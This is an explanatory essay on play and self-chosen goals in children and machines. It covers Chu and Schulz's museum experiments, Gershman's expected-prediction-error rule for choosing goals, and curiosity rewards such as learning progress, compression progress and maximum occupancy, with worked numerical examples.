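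An agent can have reasons for how it pursues a goal even if it had no practical reason to choose that goal. Once the girl has decided to go down backwards, she has to turn round at the top and hold on to the sides. Facing forwards would now be a mistake, although it would get her to the bottom just as well. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, call behaviour like this *conditionally rational*, because the child makes up a goal, with its own costs and rewards, and then pursues it efficiently.

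In one sense all goal-directed behaviour is like this. Samuel Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". Hume thought that reason finds the means to what people want but does not supply their basic wants. Still, a hungry woman does not choose to want bread, whereas the girl chose to go down backwards and could have chosen something else.

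### Fetching pencils and stickers

Chu and Schulz tested whether young children play in this way, with visitors to a children's museum in Boston. They first asked whether children recognise play by its inefficiency. In Experiment 1, 24 children aged three to six saw three stories on a laptop, each about two characters with the same task. The experimenter said that one character would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play, and asked them to guess which was playing.

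In the first story, one character picked up sticks from the ground for a campfire, while the other jumped for out-of-reach sticks in a tree. In the second, one ran straight to a box to fetch a key, and the other hopped towards it in a spiral. The third was a still picture of two lift panels, one with a single button lit and the other with fifteen. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character every time, nine chose it twice, and one never did, so children chose the inefficient character in 60 of the 72 answers.

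This evidence is only suggestive. The children had to choose one of the two characters, so they may have been ruling out the efficient one instead of recognising the other one's play. Hopping in a spiral is also more eye-catching than running in a straight line, and the experimenter knew which answer she hoped for. Chu and Schulz add that if she had asked who was being naughty or silly, the children might have pointed to the same character.

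Experiment 2 is more informative because the children acted for themselves. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall at three heights, the highest within a child's reach only by jumping. The other room had a box of stickers at the centre of a zigzag spiral of coloured dots and tape. Each of 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched something from both rooms, once as a favour and once as play. For the favour, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked for help. For play, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child "play a game" of trying to get them.

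Seven of the 38 children chose a harder option than they needed to when they were helping, and 25 did when they were playing. The difference was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children who fetched them as a favour walked straight to the box, but 12 of the 19 who were playing followed the spiral or made the task harder in some other way. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players took one from the wall, and so did 7 of 19 helpers, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The pencils were also a weaker test, because the lowest one on the wall was within easy reach but still counted as a harder option.

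The children played purposefully. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. Some added difficulties that nobody had planned. One child used her first pencil to swat at another. Six went round the spiral twice, one walked it backwards, and one went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before setting off again.

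The children finish at the same box with the same stickers whichever route they take, so only a history utility can explain why they take the longer one. If a child's goal is to reach the box along the spiral, following the line is efficient, and cutting across the carpet fails to achieve the goal.

### A harder game of hide-and-seek

Experiments 3A and 3B used searching instead of fetching. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of a room or somewhere among twelve drawers on the other. A child who starts with the single drawer has an even chance of finding the ball at once. Otherwise she opens 6.5 more drawers on average, so she can expect to open 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 4.25 in all. If she starts with the twelve, she can expect to open 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 13 = 9.75.

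In the practical version, the children were looking for a ball to roll down a ramp or a button whose music would make a puppet dance. The button might be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. This time the children wanted the result for themselves, so helping someone else could not explain any greater efficiency. In the play version, the experimenter proposed a game of hide-and-seek and asked which drawers or which toy the child wanted to play with.

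| Experiment | Children | Costlier option, practical task | Costlier option, play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, fetching | 38 aged four and five | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| 3A, searching | 40 aged four and five | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| 3B, searching | 40 aged four and five | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| 3B, searching | 29 aged three | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

The older children clearly preferred the easier search in the practical task and lost that preference in play. It is less certain that they preferred the harder search in play. In Experiment 3A, 24 of 40 chose it, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.27), but in the replication 30 of 40 did. Confusion alone does not explain these choices. Before the children began to search, the experimenter asked which side would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the ball or the music. Even among those who had chosen the harder search, 15 of 24 in Experiment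 3A and 21 of 30 in the replication answered correctly.

The three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set either way, and only 12 of the 29 could say which search was easier. They may not have noticed the extra effort, or the twelve drawers may have been too tempting. Chu and Schulz also suggest that three-year-olds may care less about efficiency and be inclined to treat any request as a chance to play.

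Most children who chose the harder search went about it sensibly. Of the 22 who chose the toy with eight buttons and did not find the music on the first press, 18 pressed the buttons in order around the circle, including all eight three-year-olds. The camera angle hid too much of the drawers to allow a similar count.

The search experiments have a weakness that the fetching experiment avoids. In the practical task, the child decided where to start looking for a ball that might be on either side. In the play task, she decided which game to play, and hide-and-seek with one drawer ends as soon as it starts. So she may have been choosing a better game rather than a worse way of finding the ball. That fits the idea that players choose goals for the sake of pursuing them, but it does not show them taking unnecessary trouble to get the same result. The practical task also always came first, so some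 children may have wanted a change after an easy success.

### What the children were choosing

In all these tasks an adult supplied the target, and the children chose only how much effort to put into reaching it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how children choose their level of effort than of how they choose a goal when none is given. Chu and Schulz suspect that children also enjoy arbitrary rewards. They predict that children would run faster down a hallway for thirty "balloop points" than for a part needed to mend a toy, and would rather tidy pencils into a box with a hole in the bottom. They have not tested either prediction.

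The word "play" might also have affected the results, perhaps because the children were showing that they knew what a game is or doing as the experimenter asked. Chu and Schulz doubt that the word explains much, since games usually come with ready-made rules and these children invented their own. Obedience could explain a single trip round the spiral, but it does not explain five trips well.

Children don't enjoy all extra effort. Chu and Schulz remark that few would walk twice as far to the school bus for pleasure. Children may enjoy a difficulty partly because they chose it. In that case, a child who chose the spiral might enjoy it less if an adult ordered her to follow it, even though she would take the same steps.

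Choosing a goal also seems to make people value it. In her doctoral thesis, *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu (2023) reports that adults and children aged four to six stuck with the goals they had chosen even when an easier alternative was available. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe a similar finding from a task in which people moved across a simple grid towards either of two equally distant targets. After they set off, a seemingly random disruption pushed them closer to the other target. Switching would have been more efficient, but most people kept going towards their first choice.

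These people had no prior reason to prefer one target, and only their choice set it apart. An arbitrary goal can therefore guide behaviour. Some of them may have stayed on course just to avoid the effort of planning again, so the result does not prove that they had come to value the target for its own sake.

### Why foolish goals might be useful

Children could learn a lot by exploring efficiently, so it is odd that they prefer to invent pointless problems. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that goals help people think, even when they are foolish or impossible. A goal contains structured information that people can use to make and judge plans.

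One game Chu and Schulz mention is crossing the dining room without touching the floor. A boy who only wants to do something new has almost nothing to guide him. Once he decides to cross the room this way, he knows what would count as success and which plans can't work. He has to work out whether he can step from the chair to the sofa and, if he can't, find something to put between them. He may discover that a tray slides on carpet, which he would never have investigated for its own sake. The plan can also last beyond the game. Chu and colleagues argue that people can pass on hypotheses and plans without the motives that first produced them, and that later generations can adapt them.

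A useful goal, such as reaching a jar on a high shelf, would give the boy as much structure, so structure doesn't explain why he would choose a goal that serves no need. Chu and Schulz answer that an agent who explores only where it expects to gain information will miss things it doesn't know how to look for. An agent at play changes the usual costs and rewards, and so tries things that no sensible plan would have included. Chu and Schulz suggest that play may be rewarding because it involves thinking rather than because it leads to learning.

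Some indirect evidence supports this. Chu found that adults and children endorse speculative ideas, even implausible ones, mainly according to how well the ideas answer the question at hand. If people judge ideas this way, inventing a question could help them have ideas. But none of the experiments measured whether the children who walked the spiral had more ideas than those who went straight to the stickers. Chu and Schulz call their larger claims speculative, as does the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

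Even if the account is correct, it concerns the function of choosing foolish goals. The boy is trying to cross the room, not to improve his thinking. The account also doesn't explain how he chose that goal out of the many possible ones.

### Machines that set their own goals

Computer scientists face the same question when they build agents that choose what to learn. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) call an agent *autotelic* if it can set its own goals and learn to achieve them using its own learning signals. They apply the word to an agent, whereas philosophers of play apply it to an activity. An agent that is autotelic in this sense need not value its goals for their own sake.

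Such agents usually rely on *goal-conditioned rewards*. In the standard model, a designer fixes the reward in advance, as with the 10 points for getting the loaf. Here the reward depends on a goal g, which can change:

R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

If the goal g is the top of the ladder, the agent earns a reward of 1 there and nothing anywhere else. If g changes to the foot of the chute, the agent earns its reward there instead. It learns a policy that takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about the playground while pursuing one goal can help with the next. Chu and Schulz cite work in this area from as early as 1993.

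A machine of this kind is conditionally rational by design, since it looks for the best way to reach whatever g happens to be. The difficult part is choosing g. The agent could draw goals at random, but it would waste much of its time on goals that are trivial or impossible. Children seem to do better. Sigaud and colleagues describe them as organising their own learning by avoiding goals that are too easy or too hard. (They also warn that an agent with no regard for what people want from it would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they propose agents whose choice of goals a teacher can influence.)

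### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In a December 2025 paper, Gershman proposes a rule for choosing g. He calls it a *subjective function* because the score it gives a goal depends on the agent's own state, including its expectations. At the lower of two levels, the agent tries to reach its current goal, and at the upper level it decides which goal to have.

The lower level uses the value of a goal,

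V_g(s) = E[R_g(s₀) + γR_g(s₁) + γ²R_g(s₂) + …],

which is the expected discounted reward when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy for reaching g. To keep the figures simple, suppose that an attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and ignore the discount for delay. V is then just the agent's chance of success. (For the games player, V scored a whole episode. Here it covers only the prospects of reaching one goal.)

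The agent doesn't know V and has to learn an estimate of it, V̂. At each step, it compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects:

δₜ = R_g(sₜ) + γV̂_g(sₜ₊₁) − V̂_g(sₜ).

This is the *prediction error*, and it is positive when things go better than expected. Learning means adjusting V̂ to make these errors smaller.

The upper level scores a goal by its *expected prediction error*, which is the discounted sum of all the prediction errors the agent can expect while pursuing it. The sum turns out to be simple. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second error, once discounted, contains −γV̂(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later step. What remains is the rewards, whose expected sum is V, and the very first estimate:

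U_g = V_g − V̂_g.

A goal therefore scores well if the agent would do better at it than expected. The cancelling works only if V̂ stays fixed or changes slowly while the agent adds up the errors. With invented figures, the girl's options on the slide might look like this.

| Goal | Actual prospects, V | Expected prospects, V̂ | Score, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide down feet first (mastered) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
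| Leap from the ladder to the swings (hopeless) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Slide down backwards (learnable) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agent that chose goals by V would keep picking the ordinary slide, while one that chooses by U goes down backwards. As it succeeds, its estimate V̂ rises. The score falls to 0.1 when V̂ reaches 0.5 and to 0 when V̂ reaches 0.6, so the agent moves on to something else. Gershman describes the finished goal as "quenched" and gives the example of a maze. Someone who has found the way out doesn't stand at the exit enjoying the victory, but an agent rewarded for being there would stay if it could.

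The score can also be negative. If the girl thinks her chance of landing a somersault is 0.7 when it is really 0.3, the somersault scores −0.4 and she avoids it. Gershman uses this to explain why people sometimes avoid information, as when those at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and decline genetic testing. This is a drawback for a learner, because an overconfident agent would avoid the goals that could correct its estimate of its own ability.

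The source of the 0.6 is puzzling. If the girl knew that her chance of sliding backwards successfully was 0.6, she would expect 0.6, and the score would be 0. An agent can't use its best estimate of a goal to predict that it will beat that estimate. Gershman says that the upper level has to anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, so it needs another source of information, such as a record of past surprises. This is plausible, since a child who has often learnt new tricks faster than she expected can guess that it will happen again, even if she still doubts that she can learn this one.

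### Returning to old goals and fooling oneself

The rule explains why the girl turns round on the slide, but it doesn't explain the hour she spent sliding in the ordinary way. After a few turns she knew what would happen, so the score should have been close to 0. Gershman has a fuller version that gives some weight, α, to the value of the goal itself:

αV + (1 − α)U.

With α at 0.5, the ordinary slide is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Going down backwards starts at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so she tries it. Once she has learnt what to expect, going backwards is worth only 0.3, and she returns to sliding feet first. This seems closer to how children play at a real playground, but the extra term only represents that she likes reaching some goals, without explaining why.

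A second problem is that an agent able to choose its own rewards might decide that every state is wonderful and stay where it is. Gershman argues that expected prediction error removes the incentive to do this. If everything is rewarding, the agent soon expects reward, just as a girl who counts every slide as a triumph soon expects triumph, and V − V̂ becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

She could also cheat by keeping her expectations low. Suppose she has run out of new things to try and has a 0.6 chance of getting down backwards, but keeps telling herself it is 0.2. Then every success is a pleasant surprise. Gershman replies that an agent that slows its learning will also do worse at reaching its goals. But this may not deter an agent that cares only about surprise. If refusing to learn lowers her chance to 0.4, she still scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while a girl who correctly estimates her chance at 0.6 scores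 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Gershman's rule makes self-deception harder but does not rule it out, because honesty scores higher only if success itself carries enough weight. With α at 0.8, the honest girl gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the self-deceiver gets 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. With α at 0.5, they tie. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

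### Whether the rule explains the children

Gershman cites Chu and Schulz in support of his theory. He suggests that jumping for a pencil or following a spiral gives less predictable results than the easy option, and so teaches children how good they are at jumping or at following a line. This is plausible for the jump. But four- and five-year-olds can already walk along a line on a carpet, and all but one of those who took the long way round kept to it. Their prospects and expectations were probably both high, which would put the score near 0. It is particularly hard to see why a child in search of surprise would go round five times, as one did.

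Chu and Schulz conclude instead that rewards tied to learning do not adequately account for human play, because children go to needless effort even after they have acquired the skills involved. Researchers could test the two views by letting children practise the spiral until they can follow it without thinking. If surprise attracts them, they should then lose interest in it or start walking it backwards.

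The theory has better evidence on other points. Gershman cites a gambling study in which people's reported momentary happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors, and experiments in which people preferred tasks at which they were improving. These findings suggest that people like doing better than expected, though a person can like a pleasant surprise without having chosen the activity to get one.

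### Two levels or one

Gershman concedes that a modeller can rewrite any two-level process in which an agent picks its own goals as a single ordinary, or "flat", decision process with more information in its states. Such an agent may therefore be less different than it seems from the woman on her errand, whose goal is fixed before she leaves home.

For the girl, the enlarged state would record where she is, her current goal, and what she expects of each goal. Choosing a goal becomes another action, like climbing or letting go of the rail. The reward at each step is the prediction error. This process has one reward function, which never changes, so she now appears to have had a single goal all along, which was to be pleasantly surprised, and to have gone down backwards as a means to it.

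The rewriting can't show by itself that the girl's choice was instrumental, just as a utility function made to fit the twitching robot's behaviour can't show what the robot was trying to achieve. The flat and two-level models predict the same behaviour as long as each finds the best policy, so a conclusion about motive that held in only one notation would reflect the notation rather than the girl's motive.

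A better reason to suspect that the choice is instrumental also applies to the two-level version. Gershman's agent selects g because g has the highest expected prediction error. If a puzzle had an expected error of 0.5, the agent would immediately drop the goal of going down backwards. It therefore has no attachment to that particular goal when it chooses it.

This doesn't settle the matter either. The family at the beach could swap digging for swimming without using either as a productive means to their fun. Similarly, the girl can't do better than expected at going down backwards without going down, so doing better than expected isn't a separate product of the activity. The important question is whether the agent would take the surprise without the pursuit. The agent that gains by keeping its expectations low comes close to this, since it gives up some success at its goal for a larger error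 signal. An agent that refused to keep its expectations low for this purpose, and wanted to do better than expected at something it was really trying to do, would value a kind of activity.

Either way, an agent can choose a goal without a practical reason and still have a reason. Nobody needs the girl to reach the bottom backwards, but her choice still reflects an interest that she did not choose along with the goal. Any agent that selects goals must have some such interest or choose at random. If it also chose the standard by which it selects, it would need another standard for that choice, and so on. The flat model makes the unchosen standard explicit. Having such a standard would threaten play for its own sake only if the standard had to be something other than an activity, such as food or safety.

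Gershman prefers two levels partly because fixing the goal lets the agent plan over far fewer states and ignore everything relevant only to other goals. The drawback is that the agent may persist with a bad goal for too long. He also thinks two levels fit psychology better. Having a baby, for example, changes what a parent finds rewarding, whereas someone choosing where to pick berries wants berries throughout. A flat model would need a rule, even before the birth, for everything the parent would come to value after it.

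Because real agents can't compute the best policy for everything, this difference may show in their behaviour. A flat agent with unlimited computing power would reconsider at every step and switch whenever another goal became more attractive. People on the grid kept to their first target even after the disruption brought the other one closer, as one would expect of an agent that chooses a goal and then treats it as settled for a while.

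### An unfinished theory

Gershman says his framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". Nobody yet knows which settings of α and the other parameters would make an agent cover many goals efficiently, or whether the method would work with a vast number of goals. It is also unknown whether the theory can predict which goals particular people choose.

The simplest form of the theory treats a goal as a state to reach. This suits the top of a ladder better than the children's spiral, because the reward R_g would be the same at the sticker box however a child got there, and with any discount for delay she would do best to walk straight to it. Gershman notes that the setup extends to other kinds of reward function, and a modeller could also include the path in the state, as for the hiker who disliked retracing her steps. But the number of possible goals then grows enormously,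 since every route to the box could be a separate goal. The rule can compare going down backwards with going down head first only after the girl has thought of both.

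## Curiosity and other rewards that come from the agent itself

A girl who explores the playground is more likely to think of a new way down the slide. Exploration can be entirely practical, as when someone tries one key after another to open a door. But people also explore when they have no use for what they find out. Decision theorists can calculate the value of practical exploration, and any exploration beyond what that value justifies needs another explanation.

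### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects its later decisions to be if it finds something out first. If o is what the agent might observe, a is the action it takes afterwards and U is its utility, then

VOI = E[maxₐ E(U | a, o)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is the best the agent could do after an observation, averaged over everything it might observe. The last term is the best it can do with what it already knows.

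Suppose the woman who wants a loaf has two bakeries nearby. The closer one sells out half the time. A loaf from there is worth 10 to her, and a wasted trip is worth 0. The farther one always has bread, but the longer walk reduces the value of the loaf to 6. If she doesn't call ahead, the closer bakery is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so she goes to the farther one and gets 6. If she calls the closer bakery first, she can go there when it has bread and to the farther one when it doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average. The call is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2, and she makes it if the trouble of calling is less than that.

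Then a bread van stops outside her door. A loaf from the van is worth 11, because she hardly has to walk. She is as unsure as before whether the near bakery has sold out, but she will buy from the van no matter what the baker tells her, so the call is now worth 11 − 11 = 0. An agent that explores only to make better decisions would not call, because no answer could change what it does.

A curious woman might telephone anyway. If knowing is worth c to her in itself, she calls whenever c is greater than the trouble of calling. Like the fog on the summit, the van makes the activity useless without preventing it. In a version of the shortcut test, on a morning without the van, a neighbour who already knows which bakeries have bread offers to fetch the loaf without telling her where he bought it. If she wanted the information only for the sake of the loaf, she has no reason to refuse.

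A curious person may want to know the answer to a question, or she may want the enjoyment of finding it out. If a friend reads her the solution to a crossword, she learns the answer but loses the chance to work it out. The difference matters for machines that computer scientists call curious, because a reward for learning may fit only one of these wishes.

### Prediction error and the noise trap

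To make an agent curious, designers give it an *intrinsic reward*, which they compute from the agent's own learning, predictions or behaviour and not from its success at an outside task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the main kinds. One of the simplest is prediction error. The agent has a model f that predicts the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens:

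rₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖.

Unlike Gershman's expected prediction error, this reward rises with unpleasant surprises as well as pleasant ones. If the model outputs probabilities, a designer can instead use −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. An outcome with p = 1 earns 0, and one with p = 0.1 earns about 2.3.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes a simulated zebrafish whose predictive model supplies its reward but isn't used for planning. Because better predictions don't improve the fish's planning, its curiosity is not a form of practical exploration.

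The reward normally fades as an agent gets to know a place, and the agent moves on. But it fades only if the agent's model can improve. The best possible model of a fair die gives each face a one in six chance, so the agent earns a reward of ln 6, about 1.8, on every throw, however many times it has thrown the die. A television showing static gives even more reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore watch the static forever, although it has nothing to learn there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

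Belikov describes a partial remedy. A second model learns to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it, and the designer computes the error only from features that help with this guess. This excludes static, which gives no clue to what the agent did. The remedy looks less promising for the die. A change of face suggests that the agent threw it, so features that record the face may still be included.

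### Learning progress

A different solution is to reward the agent for becoming less wrong. The designer lets the model learn from an event and compares the errors that the old and new versions make about it:

rₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f_old(sₜ, aₜ)‖ − ‖sₜ₊₁ − f_new(sₜ, aₜ)‖.

This is *learning progress*. Suppose a girl can play with a light switch she already understands, a toy piano, or a television showing static. The invented figures below show her average error with each one over successive rounds of ten tries.

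| Toy | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy piano | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If she is rewarded for errors, she watches the static the whole time. With a reward for progress, she goes to the piano instead, where she gains 0.3 between the first and second rounds and another 0.3 by the third. After that the piano gives her no more reward, so she looks for something else. The progress reward never draws her to the switch, which is too easy, or to the static, which she can't learn.

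Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried this on a real robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, hit or only look at. The robot could turn its head, strike with a paw and crouch to bite, and it predicted what its sensors would register after each movement. It sorted its experiences into groups of similar situations, kept a separate predictor for each group, and tracked how fast each predictor's errors had been falling. It usually chose the movement from which it expected the most progress, but sometimes chose one at random.

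The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. At first it bit and hit regardless of what was in front of it. Later it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite and hitting the toy it could hit. Nobody had rewarded it for either or planned the order. But the researchers had picked the few movements and sensor readings in advance, so the experiment shows that learning progress can organise exploration among a small set of options, not that it could do so in a whole playground.

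### Compression progress as a theory of fun

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed the first formal methods for artificial curiosity, applied the same idea to memory. A learner that discovers a pattern in what it has observed can store its observations in fewer bits. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he proposes that the saving is the reward:

r = C_old(h) − C_new(h),

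where h is everything the learner has observed so far, and C_old and C_new are the numbers of bits it needs for h before and after it learns. Schmidhuber offers this *compression progress* as an account of what fun is, and he has applied it to jokes, music, art and science.

Suppose a tune has 64 notes, each one of eight pitches. A listener who hears no pattern needs 3 bits per note, or 192 bits in all, to encode it. Then she notices that the second half repeats the first, so she needs only 96 bits for the first half and perhaps 10 more for the instruction to repeat it. On this theory, the 86 bits she saved measure how much fun she had. Random notes would have been no fun because they would have taken 192 bits both before and after she listened. A single note that she already knew would repeat 64 times would also have been no fun, because it would have needed few bits from the start.

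The theory explains well why getting a joke is pleasant and why the joke is weaker the second time. It explains less well why people hum a tune for weeks after they know it by heart, or why the girl slid down feet first for an hour. Schmidhuber could say that she was still making small improvements. But he could say the same about any long-lasting pleasure, and he would need some evidence that the improvements were happening.

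### Where the methods stand in 2026

Computer scientists still use rewards for error and for progress, but as two options among many. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the zebrafish paper with the same main title, compares 20 intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly and sorts them into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the fly's predictions and include learning progress. Entropy rewards favour variety in what the fly senses, whether or not it learns anything. Competency rewards favour having a recognisable effect on the world.

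The simulated flies trained among obstacles and smells with no reward except the intrinsic one. Kutscher and colleagues then held each simulated fly in place on a virtual ball, as other researchers had done with real flies, and compared how the two groups turned. They also looked for a pattern known from recordings of real flies, in which activity in one small brain region weakly predicts a left or right turn about 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

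The best overall match came from a competency reward called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each run, the agent draws a random number that labels a skill. A separate network predicts the number from the states the agent visits, and the reward is higher when the prediction is better. With four equally likely skills, the reward is ln 4 when the network gives the correct number a probability of 1, and 0 when the prediction is no better than chance. The agent therefore develops four habits that an observer could tell apart. This reward produces fly-like turning, which is some evidence about flies, but it doesn't show that a fly is trying to be recognisable, because untested rewards might match its behaviour equally well.

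Kutscher and colleagues also mention studies of mice that are hard to explain by learning progress. The mice sought out varied sights and sounds independently of learning, and liked them as much or more once these were familiar. Like the children who kept walking the spiral, the mice seem to have enjoyed something from which they had little left to learn.

Belikov thinks that every reward based on information can leave an agent "camping on a toy". An agent that seeks control over what happens next may keep flipping a switch with many settings. Even an agent rewarded for gaining information about the present state of the world may keep throwing a die, because each throw gives a new result and earns another ln 6. (Information about how the die behaves does run out.) He doubts that designers can fix this by changing the agent, and suggests changing its surroundings. People addicted to video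 games eventually have to stop and eat, so he proposes experiments in which every action uses energy and the agent has to find more.

### Acting in order to keep acting

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that the goal of behaviour is variety in what an agent will do and encounter. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*, and their simulations include agents that run out of energy. On this principle, animals find food so that they can keep moving, whereas the usual assumption is that they move in order to find food.

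The agent chooses its policy to maximise

V(s₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))].

H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action in state s. It is ln 9, about 2.2, if the agent is equally likely to make any of nine moves, and 0 if it is certain to make one of them. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of what happens next, and is 0 if the action has only one possible result. The weights α and β fix how much each kind of variety counts. (This α has nothing to do with Gershman's.)

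Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose entropy because it is based on the only score that meets three conditions: rarer steps score higher, the score changes smoothly with probability, and the scores of successive steps add up to the score of the whole path. Up to a constant factor, that score is −ln p, where p is the probability of the step. For example, a step with a one-in-nine chance scores ln 9, and two such steps form a path with a one-in-81 chance, which scores ln 81, or twice as much.

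An agent that has starved can no longer vary what it does, so its future is worth 0, and this alone makes food worth seeking. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0, and an agent with nine possible moves has the energy for one more step. One move leads to food that will last forever, and the other eight lead to starvation. Once fed, the agent can choose freely at every step, which is worth 2.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22. If it picks its next move at random, it gets 2.2 for the variety now and a one-in-nine chance of 0.9 × 22 = 19.8 later, for an expected total of 4.4. If it goes straight to the food, it gets nothing for variety now but is certain to get the 19.8. It therefore goes straight to the food, although it puts no value on eating itself.

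In the main simulation, the agent moved around a grid of four rooms with a small food source in a corner of each. It had nine possible moves, including staying put. Every step used one unit of energy, a visit to a food source restored 10, and the agent could store up to 100. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared this occupancy agent with two others. One was rewarded for food and made enough random moves to match the occupancy agent's survival, and the other moved entirely at random. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent stored up energy and roamed through all four rooms. The food-rewarded agent spent most of its time around one food source, and the random agent died before visiting much of the grid. When the occupancy agent was down to 5 units of energy, it stopped wandering and headed almost straight for food.

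They also made one room noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with β above 0 valued the unpredictability, much like an agent in front of static, and spent more time in the room the larger β was. But sufficiently far-sighted agents did not get stuck, because they could not count on finding food there and hunger made them leave. Belikov hopes hunger will have the same effect in his experiments.

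The original theory assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant to its choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, dropped this assumption in what they call a toy example, a five-by-five grid with two food sources. The agent has to visit a source to find out whether it contains food. When the agent had more than 15 of its 30 units of energy, it roamed, and when it had less, it headed for food. It travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. A second agent, which sought safe states and informative observations, made the trip 3.8 times per thousand steps, even though the researchers had tuned it to choose about as randomly and live about as long as the first agent.

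The principle has several limits. In the four-room simulation, the agent is given the rules of its world from the start. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged body without such rules, and it learnt to walk, jump and spin. But they say a full theory of learning needs more work, and they leave open how an agent finds out which actions are available to it.

Entropy counts actions regardless of how much they differ. Suppose a cell contains a steady supply of food and twenty levers that do nothing. With β at 0, pulling levers at random is worth ln 20, about 3.0, at every step, while roaming the playground with nine moves is worth ln 9, about 2.2. The agent would choose the cell. A designer could avoid this by treating the twenty levers as one action, but would then be deciding what sort of variety is worth having.

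The principle also explains less about play as an agent's needs disappear. In open space, without hunger, danger or walls, the best policy is to pick every move at random. The agent still has a reason to act, but no reason to prefer one action to another. Unlike the girl on the slide, an agent that valued only variety would not keep to any goal that it didn't need for survival.

### Whether only the quantity has changed

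Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that they "abandon the idea of reward maximization", but their agent picks the policy with the highest V. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes their principle as inverting the usual picture, so that rewarding states become a means to further exploration, but it also writes the principle as a reward function whose expected total the agent maximises. A sceptic could say that every agent in this section maximises something. The woman maximises bread, the robot dog learning progress, and the wanderer in the four rooms entropy. On this view, the agents differ only in the quantity they maximise, and everything they do is still a means to it.

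The sceptic is right that these agents are maximisers. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give up only extrinsic reward, which they define as any fixed function of states and actions that doesn't depend on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of what follows. By that definition, if each slide is always worth 3 to the girl, her love of sliding is an extrinsic reward, even though she slides for the sake of sliding. So whether a reward is intrinsic in this sense is a different question from whether the agent values an activity as an end.

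An action is a productive means only if the agent is after a separate result, so the actions of these agents need not all be means. Maximising a quantity isn't enough to make an action a means, since even the twitching robot maximises some quantity. If it were enough, sliding would be a means to the 3 that a modeller assigns to it. Whether an action is a means can therefore depend on which quantity the agent maximises, and the shortcut test can be applied to each agent separately.

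An agent rewarded for prediction error will stop investigating the world if it can watch a screen of static instead, because static is always unpredictable. So it was investigating only as a means to prediction error.

Learning progress rewards the girl at the toy piano for each drop in her error. Her error fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, so she earned 0.3 each time. The total, 0.6, is the first error minus the last, because the middle error cancels out. A pill that taught her the piano instantly would take her from 0.8 to 0.2 in one step and also earn her 0.6. With any discount for delay, she would prefer the pill, as long as she measures her error on the same test throughout. Compression progress cancels in the same way for a fixed stock of observations. These rewards therefore describe someone who wants to have learnt, like the person who is glad to hear the crossword solution. To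 describe someone who would rather work out the answer, a designer would have to add a value for the working out, as with w for the hiker's walk.

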